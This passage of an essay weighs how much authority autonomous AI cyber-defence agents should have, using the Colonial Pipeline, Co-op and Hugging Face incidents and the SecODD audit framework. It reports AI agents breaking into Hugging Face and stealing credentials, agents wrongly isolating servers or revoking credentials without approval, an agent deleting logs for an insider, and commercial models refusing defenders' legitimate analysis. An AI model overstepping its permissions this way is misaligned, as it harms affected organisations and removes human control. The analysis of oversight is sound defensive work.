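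To make a better decision, an autonomous responder would have needed information on whether the attackers could get from the office network to the control network, whether the pipeline's controls still worked correctly, how much fuel customers had in storage, and how long a restart would take. It might have cut the links between the two networks and kept the fuel moving. We can only speculate about whether this would have been safe. Blount testified in writing that the control network was "not visible" during the restart and that employees had to collect readings along the pipeline by hand.

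Colonial ran some short sections manually during the outage. Its operations team considered doing the same for the whole system but decided that repairing the computers would be quicker. Blount told the senators that many of the people who knew how to run a pipeline by hand had retired or soon would.

The federal pipeline regulator later alleged that Colonial had not tested its plan for communicating during manual operation at six locations. Vinson & Elkins' *PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually* quotes the regulator's view that this "ad-hoc approach" to a manual restart increased the risk to the pipeline. Simper, in the trade magazine World Pipelines, reports that the regulator based its case on inspections in 2020 and told Colonial of the alleged failings soon afterwards. The regulator proposed penalties of $986,400. Preparation also affects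 the decision to shut down, although the allegation doesn't settle whether the supervisor should have stopped the pipeline. If a company can quickly switch to manual operation, an unnecessary shutdown does less harm, so a person or a machine can justify ordering one on weaker evidence.

### AI agents inside Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. The agents began with a malicious dataset that ran their code on one of the machines that process uploads. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how, from there, they collected passwords and other credentials and spread to several groups of servers over a weekend.

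The company later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The actions ran from early on Thursday 9 July to the afternoon of Monday 13 July, an average of nearly three a minute. The total includes actions on other organisations' systems, which the agents used to reach Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed, but together they gradually opened a way in.

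Human attackers can't keep up that pace without rest, but the defenders still had more than seconds to respond. The agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems, according to the company's account, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. An analyst with a clear warning on the first day would have had time to investigate and contain the attack.

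Hugging Face was already using a language model to sort its security alerts, and the company discovered the intrusion by connecting several signals the model had picked out. In its disclosure, Hugging Face doesn't say when the first strong signal appeared or how long it took for a person to see it, but it says it has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that a serious alert could previously have waited until Monday. If so, the delay came from the way Hugging Face notified its staff, and an automatic phone call might have saved as much time as automatic containment.

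The defenders didn't know who was attacking them when they closed the paths that had let the dataset run code, removed the agents' access, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. Three days after the last recorded action, Hugging Face still didn't know which language model the agents had used. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke OpenAI's credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that this was how OpenAI found out it was responsible for the attack. The exchange is evidence beyond the defenders' own account that they had dealt with those credentials, but it doesn't confirm that they had acted quickly.

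### AI in the investigation

Hugging Face also used language models to investigate the attack. The models went through the log of the agents' actions, built a timeline, listed the credentials the agents had touched and separated real damage from activity meant to distract. They also deciphered most of the commands the agents had encrypted. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days, but nobody did the same work by hand for comparison. Still, people would have struggled to read 17,000 events while the attack was going on.

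Hugging Face first tried commercial models, which refused to help. To analyse the attack, the company had to send them real attack commands, and their safety filters couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. An autonomous responder built on a commercial model could fail for the same reason when it reads the evidence it needs. A test that uses only mild or artificial attack data might not reveal the problem.

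To contain the agents during the weekend, such a responder would have needed to distinguish a malicious dataset from an unusual but legitimate one, and to know which services used each credential. Stopping one processing machine would have required little authority and probably done little harm. Revoking credentials across several groups of servers could have interrupted the site for its users, so the responder would have needed explicit permission.

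Stopping the first machine early might have ended the attack or only redirected it. Hugging Face noted that agents can test more routes than human attackers and replace a failed one faster. The record of 17,600 actions doesn't show which outcome would have followed, because nobody shut the agents out that early. Asking OpenAI to stop the agents might have been the most effective response, but the defenders didn't know the agents were OpenAI's.

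Establishing the damage took longer than containing the attack. On 16 July, Hugging Face reported that the agents had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and said it was still checking whether they had reached customers' data. Its later reconstruction added details about customer content. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no sign of a large theft in the logs does not prove that nothing left the network. According to the website Breached.company, the first news reports also described one agent attacking over one weekend, and later investigations corrected both points. Anyone who judged the response in the first week would have relied on a partly wrong account.

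### Costs borne by customers and the public

In all these cases, the people who decided what to shut down bore only part of the harm. Co-op supplies other, separately owned co-operative societies, which the intruders didn't attack but whose deliveries were disrupted when Co-op's warehouses went back to paper. Co-op also runs what it calls lifeline stores in the Scottish Highlands and on islands, where customers can't simply go to another shop. A missed delivery there does more harm than the same missed delivery in a city, a difference that software valuing each delivery by its price would not have accounted for. The company therefore had to consider which stores to supply first.

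The public bore much of the harm from the Colonial attack. Blount said that on the first day he worried most about ambulances and other emergency services. But when a senator asked whether the company's earlier cost-benefit analyses had included the effect of a cyberattack on consumers or the economy, he replied, "I would not say that we approached it that way." An autonomous responder trained on such an analysis would not have accounted for the fuel shortage unless someone had added that effect to the analysis.

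Leaving out some of the public's losses can bias a decision in either direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unnecessary shutdown causes losses of 10 units for a pipeline company and 90 for the public, through fuel shortages, and that a necessary one saves the company 500. If the company counts only its own losses, it should shut down when the probability of an attack on its controls exceeds 10 ÷ 510, or about 2%. Adding the public's losses from the shortage raises that threshold to 100 ÷ 600, or about 17%. But an attack on the controls could also cause a spill that harms people nearby. If a necessary shutdown also saves the public 4,500 units, the threshold falls to 100 ÷ 5,100, or about 2% again, so a company that counted the shortage but not the spill would wait too long to shut down.

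Outsiders can also suffer when a company contains an attack too late or not at all. The agents that attacked Hugging Face reached it through other organisations' systems, so earlier containment there might have protected it. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. Each replacement is a small job, but many of them can take more work than rebuilding a few servers. Colonial's ransom payment may have harmed future victims. The FBI discourages such payments because they make attacks more profitable.

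People also reduced some of this harm after making the main decision. While Colonial repaired its systems, it gave daily briefings to the Department of Energy, and the government let truck drivers work longer hours and carry more fuel. During the attack on Co-op, the company called the technology directors of the independent societies to describe the signs of intrusion it had found. An autonomous responder can alert other companies, probably faster than a person could, but it can't change the rules on truck drivers' hours. The harm from a shutdown depends partly on how soon someone contacts the officials who can change them.

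## Setting in advance what a machine may do alone

Colonial's supervisor could stop the pipeline without asking anyone because the company had already given every employee that authority. An organisation can also decide in advance what a machine may do alone. Nobody has time during an attack to work out whether software or an analyst would do less harm, but a security team can do this beforehand for each kind of system and response, and set the software's permissions accordingly. In a 2023 study of autonomous cyber defence, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and Britain's Alan Turing Institute noted that even human defenders rarely have full authority to act without approval.

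### Combinations of asset, time, data and response

SecODD, the framework in which Kang and colleagues present the migration scenario, borrows an idea from self-driving cars. A car's operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as roads, speeds and weather, in which it may drive itself. SecODD defines a similar set for a defensive agent:

*permitted set ⊆ assets × times × data sensitivity × responses*

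The organisation lists which combinations of these four things it permits, and the agent may act alone only within that list. Kang and colleagues give an example of the limits a company might choose.

| | Agent may act alone | Agent may not act alone |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Computers that run no live service; accounts confined to a test environment | Services that customers use; access roles in live systems |
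| Time | Normal supervised operation; approved periods with few changes | Maintenance, migrations, software releases and periods when changes are frozen |
| Data | Public, internal or of low sensitivity | Sensitive personal data; trade secrets |
| Response | Observe, alert, throttle, isolate one computer | Revoke credentials across the organisation; change policies that affect several organisations |

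Under these limits, the agent would usually have to wait for two people to approve isolating a live system, where ransomware does most of its harm. SecODD therefore allows exceptions, which can temporarily let the agent isolate a live server when there is a severe sign of ransomware and a recent verified report on the system's condition. But mass renaming of files during a migration may look like such a sign, so a loosely written exception would allow the mistake that the limits were meant to prevent. An intruder who could fake the sign could also use the exception to take a server offline.

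### Four control states and the chance of an override

Within these limits, the agent is always in one of four control states. In the advisory state, it proposes a response and a person decides. In the reversible state, it acts alone if staff can undo the action within a set time. In the high-impact state, it may take drastic actions that the organisation has authorised in advance, and people must review them afterwards. In the halt state, it is suspended and keeps only minimal permissions. Alarms, human overrides and failed software updates can move it between states. Staff need at least two independent ways to halt it, in case an attacker blocks one.

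Kang and colleagues define the intervention probability as the chance that a human overrides the agent in time. It depends on the agent's control state and the time of day. An organisation would estimate it from records of how quickly staff answered requests, tests of the override channel, and confirmation that someone was on call. In Kang and colleagues' audit, a team passes if it answers 95% of requests within the time limit.

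An overall average can hide poor response times at night. Suppose staff answer 97% of requests in time during the day and 60% at night. If 95% of requests come during the day, the overall figure is just over 95% and the team passes, even though it misses two in five requests at night. Sophos found that attackers launch most ransomware outside business hours, so the night figure matters more.

If the company responds by reducing the agent's authority at night, it limits the machine when people are least able to respond in its place. Employing a night shift would avoid this but would cost money. The records also show only that someone answered, and a quick click doesn't prove that the person understood the action. Kang and colleagues say that oversight requires a person who can understand the action as well as stop it.

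### Auditing the isolated server

Kang and colleagues show how an audit would treat the wrongful isolation during the approved migration. The isolation fails the authorisation test because the agent's limits did not include the migration window. It passes the other three tests because at least 95% of the required records were available, a person could have overridden the agent in time, and the rollback worked.

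The audit assigns most of the responsibility to the organisation that deployed the agent, because it had not given the agent information about its planned changes. It also finds that the supplier should have tested how the agent coped with changes in its data, and that the infrastructure provider had a duty to deliver reliable logs. The audit suspends the "Mitigation Safe Harbor" for the agent's playbook, the steps it followed. The safe harbor is SecODD's recognition that an organisation has met the framework's conditions of due care. The agent must drop to the advisory state whenever information about planned changes is missing.

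The pass for human oversight is questionable. The agent isolated the server and also froze the identity that the server's software ran under. Kang and colleagues treat the incident as reversible, but elsewhere they cite freezing such an identity on a critical system as an example of a high-impact action. If the auditor had classified it that way, the agent would have needed two approvals, and none appears in the scenario.

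In the other scenario, maintenance leaves a company's clocks slightly wrong. Time-based login codes start to fail, and an agent mistakes the failures for an attack with stolen passwords. It revokes credentials across the organisation and asks for human help only afterwards. The agent fails the audit on both authority and human oversight, and the company permanently bars it from revoking credentials across the organisation on its own.

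Kang and colleagues describe these evaluations as illustrative. The passes and failures follow from each scenario's assumptions, and nobody has measured whether organisations that use SecODD suffer less harm. The thresholds, such as 95% of records, are defaults that each organisation can change.

### Who answers for the action

After an incident, SecODD also calculates how strongly the organisation that deployed the agent should answer for the action:

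*accountability = α × (1 if the action was outside the limits) + β × (1 − intervention probability) + γ × (1 if a condition of due care failed)*

The organisation or its sector sets the weights α, β and γ. Due care has seven conditions: declared limits, timely human review, independent testing, logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, prompt safety updates, rehearsed overrides and rollbacks, and incident reports after 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days. Meeting them does not give anyone legal immunity.

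The wrongful isolation scores 1.05 if all three weights are 1, staff had a 95% chance of stopping it and no condition of due care failed. If staff had only a 10% chance of stopping it, the score rises to 1.9. This is sensible because the organisation can't shift the blame to an analyst who had no time to intervene. CSET warned that it might otherwise be unclear who was at fault when an agent overreacted, or when an attacker deceived it in a way that would not have fooled a person.

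However, the formula measures whether the organisation followed its rules, not how much harm resulted. An authorised action can score close to zero even if it ruins a business. The formula also scores only actions the agent carried out, so there is nothing to score if the agent stays in the advisory state while ransomware encrypts the network. An organisation that tried only to keep this score low would make its agents too passive, so an audit should also review attacks in which the agent could have acted and didn't.

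### When nobody can be reached

*Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) reports on a NATO workshop held in Prague in 2017. One proposal is that an agent try several ways of reaching a decision in sequence. The agent starts with patterns it learned in advance. If none fits well enough, it analyses the current situation with machine learning, provided it has the time and computing power. If it is still unsure, it asks a person, but only if it can reach one and there is time for an answer. Otherwise it works out how the attacker might respond to each option over the next few moves, and picks one. If that also fails, it falls back on a preset response, which might be to do nothing or to act on weaker evidence than usual.

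Under the NATO rule, the machine decides more when people are absent. SecODD does the reverse when information about planned changes is missing, limiting the agent to advice that nobody may read until morning. The NATO rule suits a military vehicle that has lost its radio link, but for a company server, the better choice depends on the evidence.

Suppose that nobody will be available until morning, and that an attack on the server and a wrongful isolation each do 5 units of harm a minute. Either harm would last all night because nobody can stop the attack or reconnect the server, so the length of the night doesn't affect the choice, and isolation is better whenever an attack is more likely than a migration. In the worked example, the belief in an attack was 0.3 after the alert. It stays at 0.3 if the machine can't reach the planning records, so the machine should leave the server connected.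 If the machine searches the records and finds no migration, the belief rises to about 0.67, and leaving the server connected has about twice the expected loss of isolating it. On these numbers, SecODD is right to reduce the agent's authority when information is missing, and the NATO rule is right to let the agent decide when it has the information but nobody to ask.

### When approval costs more than the mistake

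The best argument for giving machines wide authority is that an approval step can do more harm than the errors it prevents. Sasha Slankamenac, a technology architect at Dariel, told IT-Online that a firm can automate a whole investigation and still leave the response waiting for one person's approval. He suggests that company leaders might accept that 1% or 2% of actions will be wrong in processes that can tolerate an interruption.

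A short calculation shows how little time an approval may be worth:

*longest worthwhile delay = (share of wrongful proposals × harm of a wrongful action) ÷ (share of justified proposals × attack's harm per minute)*

Suppose that 2% of proposed isolations are mistaken, that each mistaken isolation would do 100 units of harm, and that a real attack does 5 units a minute. A reviewer who catches every mistake prevents an average of 2 units of harm per proposal, but each minute she takes adds an average of 4.9 units from real attacks. The approval step therefore does more harm than good if it takes longer than about 25 seconds. If she catches only half the mistakes, perhaps because she has come to rely on the machine, the limit is about 12 seconds.

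The result is different for a more drastic action. If wrongly shutting down a whole network would do 5,000 units of harm, a reviewer who catches every mistake can take up to 20 minutes to check the machine's proposal. She can also take longer when the machine is less reliable. If a wrongful isolation again does 100 units of harm, but 70% of proposals are wrongful, as in the original worked example, the limit is about 47 minutes. The same company could therefore reasonably let a machine isolate laptops without approval but require approval for a network shutdown.

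CSET recommended that policymakers set thresholds of capability and trustworthiness that an agent would have to reach before anyone authorised it to act alone, with higher thresholds for riskier decisions. The thresholds might also change with the threat, as the US military's DEFCON levels do. This would make sense if, for example, a wave of attacks on similar companies raised the share of alerts that were real. CSET left the figures to later policy guidance. At the time, companies were setting their own thresholds, and commercial secrecy made it hard for outsiders to see how.

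The argument for speed also doesn't apply to every attack. CSET pointed out that large files take time to copy, and that even automated attackers may move slowly to avoid detection. A defender may be able to slow the network during an attack to give people time to keep up.

### Mistakes that repeat and mistakes that attackers provoke

One argument for narrow authority is that a machine's mistakes can come in clusters. An error rate of 2% might mean a mistake in every 50 incidents, or none for a year and then hundreds in a minute. Suppose a faulty update renames files on 200 servers. A machine that mistakes the renaming for ransomware could isolate all 200 almost at once, doing 20,000 units of harm. An analyst might make the same mistake, but would probably hear from the owners of the first few servers before isolating the hundredth.

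One failure Kang and colleagues list in their lockout scenario is that the agent had no limit on how many accounts it could affect. If the machine could isolate only five servers an hour without approval, the faulty update would cause 500 units of harm in the first hour. An attacker could exploit such a cap by provoking five isolations and then attacking a sixth server, so the system should also urgently alert a person when it reaches the cap.

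Attackers can provoke other mistakes. In Enriquez's laboratory test, simulated attacks led Microsoft Defender to disable every account on the network. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes further ways to misuse an agent. In one scenario, a malicious insider asks an agent that installs security patches to also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. An attacker who controls a trusted agent can also steal data or disable defences while the agent appears to work normally.

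The agent should send its records to a store it can't alter, as Kang and colleagues require. Slankamenac argues that important limits belong in the agent's permissions, because an agent told in writing not to disable a privileged account will probably obey but might not. Canale's fixed policy, which kept the model from handling severe alerts, relied on the same idea. Even with such limits, an attacker can still trick the agent into misusing its remaining permissions.

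### Is a reversible action safe?

Many schemes let a machine act alone if people can undo the action. In an article for SANS, Lenny Zeltser presents the Security Autonomy Matrix, a table in which a company records how much authority it gives its agents in each security workflow. He separates five kinds of action (reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting) and gives each its own level of autonomy. From least to most autonomous, the levels are *manual* (a person does all the work), *advisory* (the AI only recommends), *supervised* (a person approves each action), *conditional* (the AI acts alone within set limits) and *independent* (people check the AI's work afterwards).

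Zeltser gives the example of an agent that removes phishing emails. It can read every mailbox without approval, but a person must approve each deletion because deleted messages may be impossible to recover. If the agent quarantines suspicious messages instead, an administrator can restore them, so the agent can handle routine removals without approval. Making removal reversible gives the agent more authority without requiring better judgement from it.

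The matrix is simpler than SecODD, but it sets a single level for each kind of action, which might not account for whether a migration is under way. Isolating a server changes its state without deleting anything, so it would probably count as writing. A company that let the agent isolate servers alone would need a separate rule suspending that permission during migrations.

Zeltser doesn't treat every reversible action as safe. He recommends weighing how far a mistake could spread against how quickly someone can reverse it. For a server, this can be written as:

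*harm of a mistake = harm per minute × minutes until someone reverses it + harm that remains*

If wrongly isolating a server does 10 units of harm a minute and someone reconnects it after 10 minutes, the total harm is 100 units. If nobody notices for five hours, the total is 3,000, although the command is just as reversible. Reconnecting the server also doesn't make up for the lost service or repair a half-finished migration.

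Staff also have to be able to reverse the action, which is difficult after a lockout like the one in Enriquez's test. Kang and colleagues require that rollbacks be rehearsed and that an agent's authority be suspended if a rehearsal fails or takes too long. At Co-op, the team blocked traffic quickly but had to rebuild about 40 systems before it could safely restore services. A rehearsal of the unblocking command alone would have missed most of that delay.

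We should also consider reversibility when judging the decision to wait, because nobody can take back data once an intruder has copied it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a large transfer is theft, which would do 1,000 units of harm, and that stopping a legitimate transfer would do 50. Stopping the transfer prevents an expected 300 units of harm and causes an expected 35. The case for letting the machine act is strong here because the response is reversible and the harm from waiting isn't. That case would disappear if the data had left before the alert.

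### Official guidance on defensive agents

Governments have begun to advise organisations on these choices, but their advice is not entirely consistent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) suggests that AI could run several response playbooks in parallel at machine speed, while people keep control of high-impact decisions. In uncertain cases, AI would propose a containment action for a person to review. The document also tells organisations to require approval for "high impact or state-changing actions". Isolating a laptop changes its state, so a strict reading would require approval for nearly all containment and leave little that AI could do at machine speed.

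The six agencies' guidance, published the same month, is more cautious and advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Cybersecurity Dive quotes a later passage that recommends human approval where "the cost of error is high". Its examples include system resets and the deletion of critical records. This criterion is easier to apply to containment, because isolating a payment server is far more disruptive than isolating a spare laptop. However, it leaves out the harm caused by delay, which may also be high.

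In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated its warnings but also said that agents could greatly strengthen cyber defence. It advised organisations to start with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and to give an agent more autonomy only as their confidence and safeguards improve. It also said they should be able to review, interrupt and, where necessary, reverse an agent's actions.

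In the United States, NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), which is still a preliminary draft, recommends that defenders define the conditions under which they would disable an AI system's autonomy while responding to a risk, according to Covington's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In May 2026, NIST (2026) was still discussing feedback on how the profile should treat AI agents, which it said could support security analysis, monitoring and response.

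### From replay to limited live use

An organisation can give a machine authority in stages and require better evidence at each one. De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun (2026), in *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations*, propose such a sequence for AI that writes searches of security records. The stages, in order, are tests of the software itself, replays of past incidents, purple-team exercises (in which mock attackers and defenders test the defences together), shadow mode and limited live use. Their system can only read data, which they consider less risky than isolating devices or disabling accounts. A machine that takes those actions on its own therefore needs at least as much testing. The researchers present the sequence as a plan and don't claim to have shown that it works in many companies.

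For the server with the renamed files, replay would be an easy way to find obvious faults, such as isolating every server during a backup. An exercise could add attacks missing from the company's records and test whether the isolation command works. In shadow mode, the team would see how often the machine would have isolated servers that turned out to be harmless. The machine could then propose isolations for approval, and later isolate a few laptops on its own before anyone considered letting it do the same with servers. Each stage tests something different, so a good replay score doesn't justify skipping the exercise.

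The amount of evidence needed can be a serious obstacle. If leaders will tolerate wrongful isolation in up to 2% of cases, a team needs 149 independent cases without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that the machine meets this standard. At one case a week, that takes nearly three years, and a supplier may replace the underlying model several times in that time. Laptops produce more cases than critical servers do, but success on laptops is weak evidence that the machine will make the right decision about a server during a migration. A small company may have to rely on its supplier's records from many customers, or keep requiring human approval before the machine isolates a server.

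### When to withdraw authority

Zeltser recommends that every grant of autonomy have an expiry date. He also suggests reviewing the grant after a significant change to the agent's model, because the agent earned its authority under the old one. In his phishing example, wrongly removing two legitimate messages in a quarter could also trigger a review.

A trigger that withdraws an agent's authority after a fixed number of mistakes has to account for how many messages the agent removes. Suppose the limit is two mistakes a quarter and 1% of removals are wrongful. An agent that removes 500 messages a quarter has a 96% chance of reaching the limit, while one that removes 20 has about a 2% chance. The busier agent would lose its authority almost every quarter, although both are equally accurate. A trigger based on the error rate and the harm done would be fairer and would also reduce the influence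 of outcome bias.

Some problems justify suspending an agent at once, including a sudden burst of containments, missing logs, a failed rollback or any attempt to use a forbidden action. Kang and colleagues also suspend an agent's authority after repeated false alarms on the same class of critical system. None of these triggers would catch an agent that ignores real attacks, so an organisation should also review an agent's authority when investigators find an intrusion that the agent dismissed.

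Withdrawing authority has a drawback too, because analysts must take over the agent's work, possibly in the middle of an attack. An intruder who knew the triggers could cause a few false alarms to get the agent suspended and then launch the real attack. The organisation can reduce this risk by suspending only the action that went wrong. For example, an agent that had wrongly isolated two servers could still throttle file changes while the on-call analyst made the isolation decisions.
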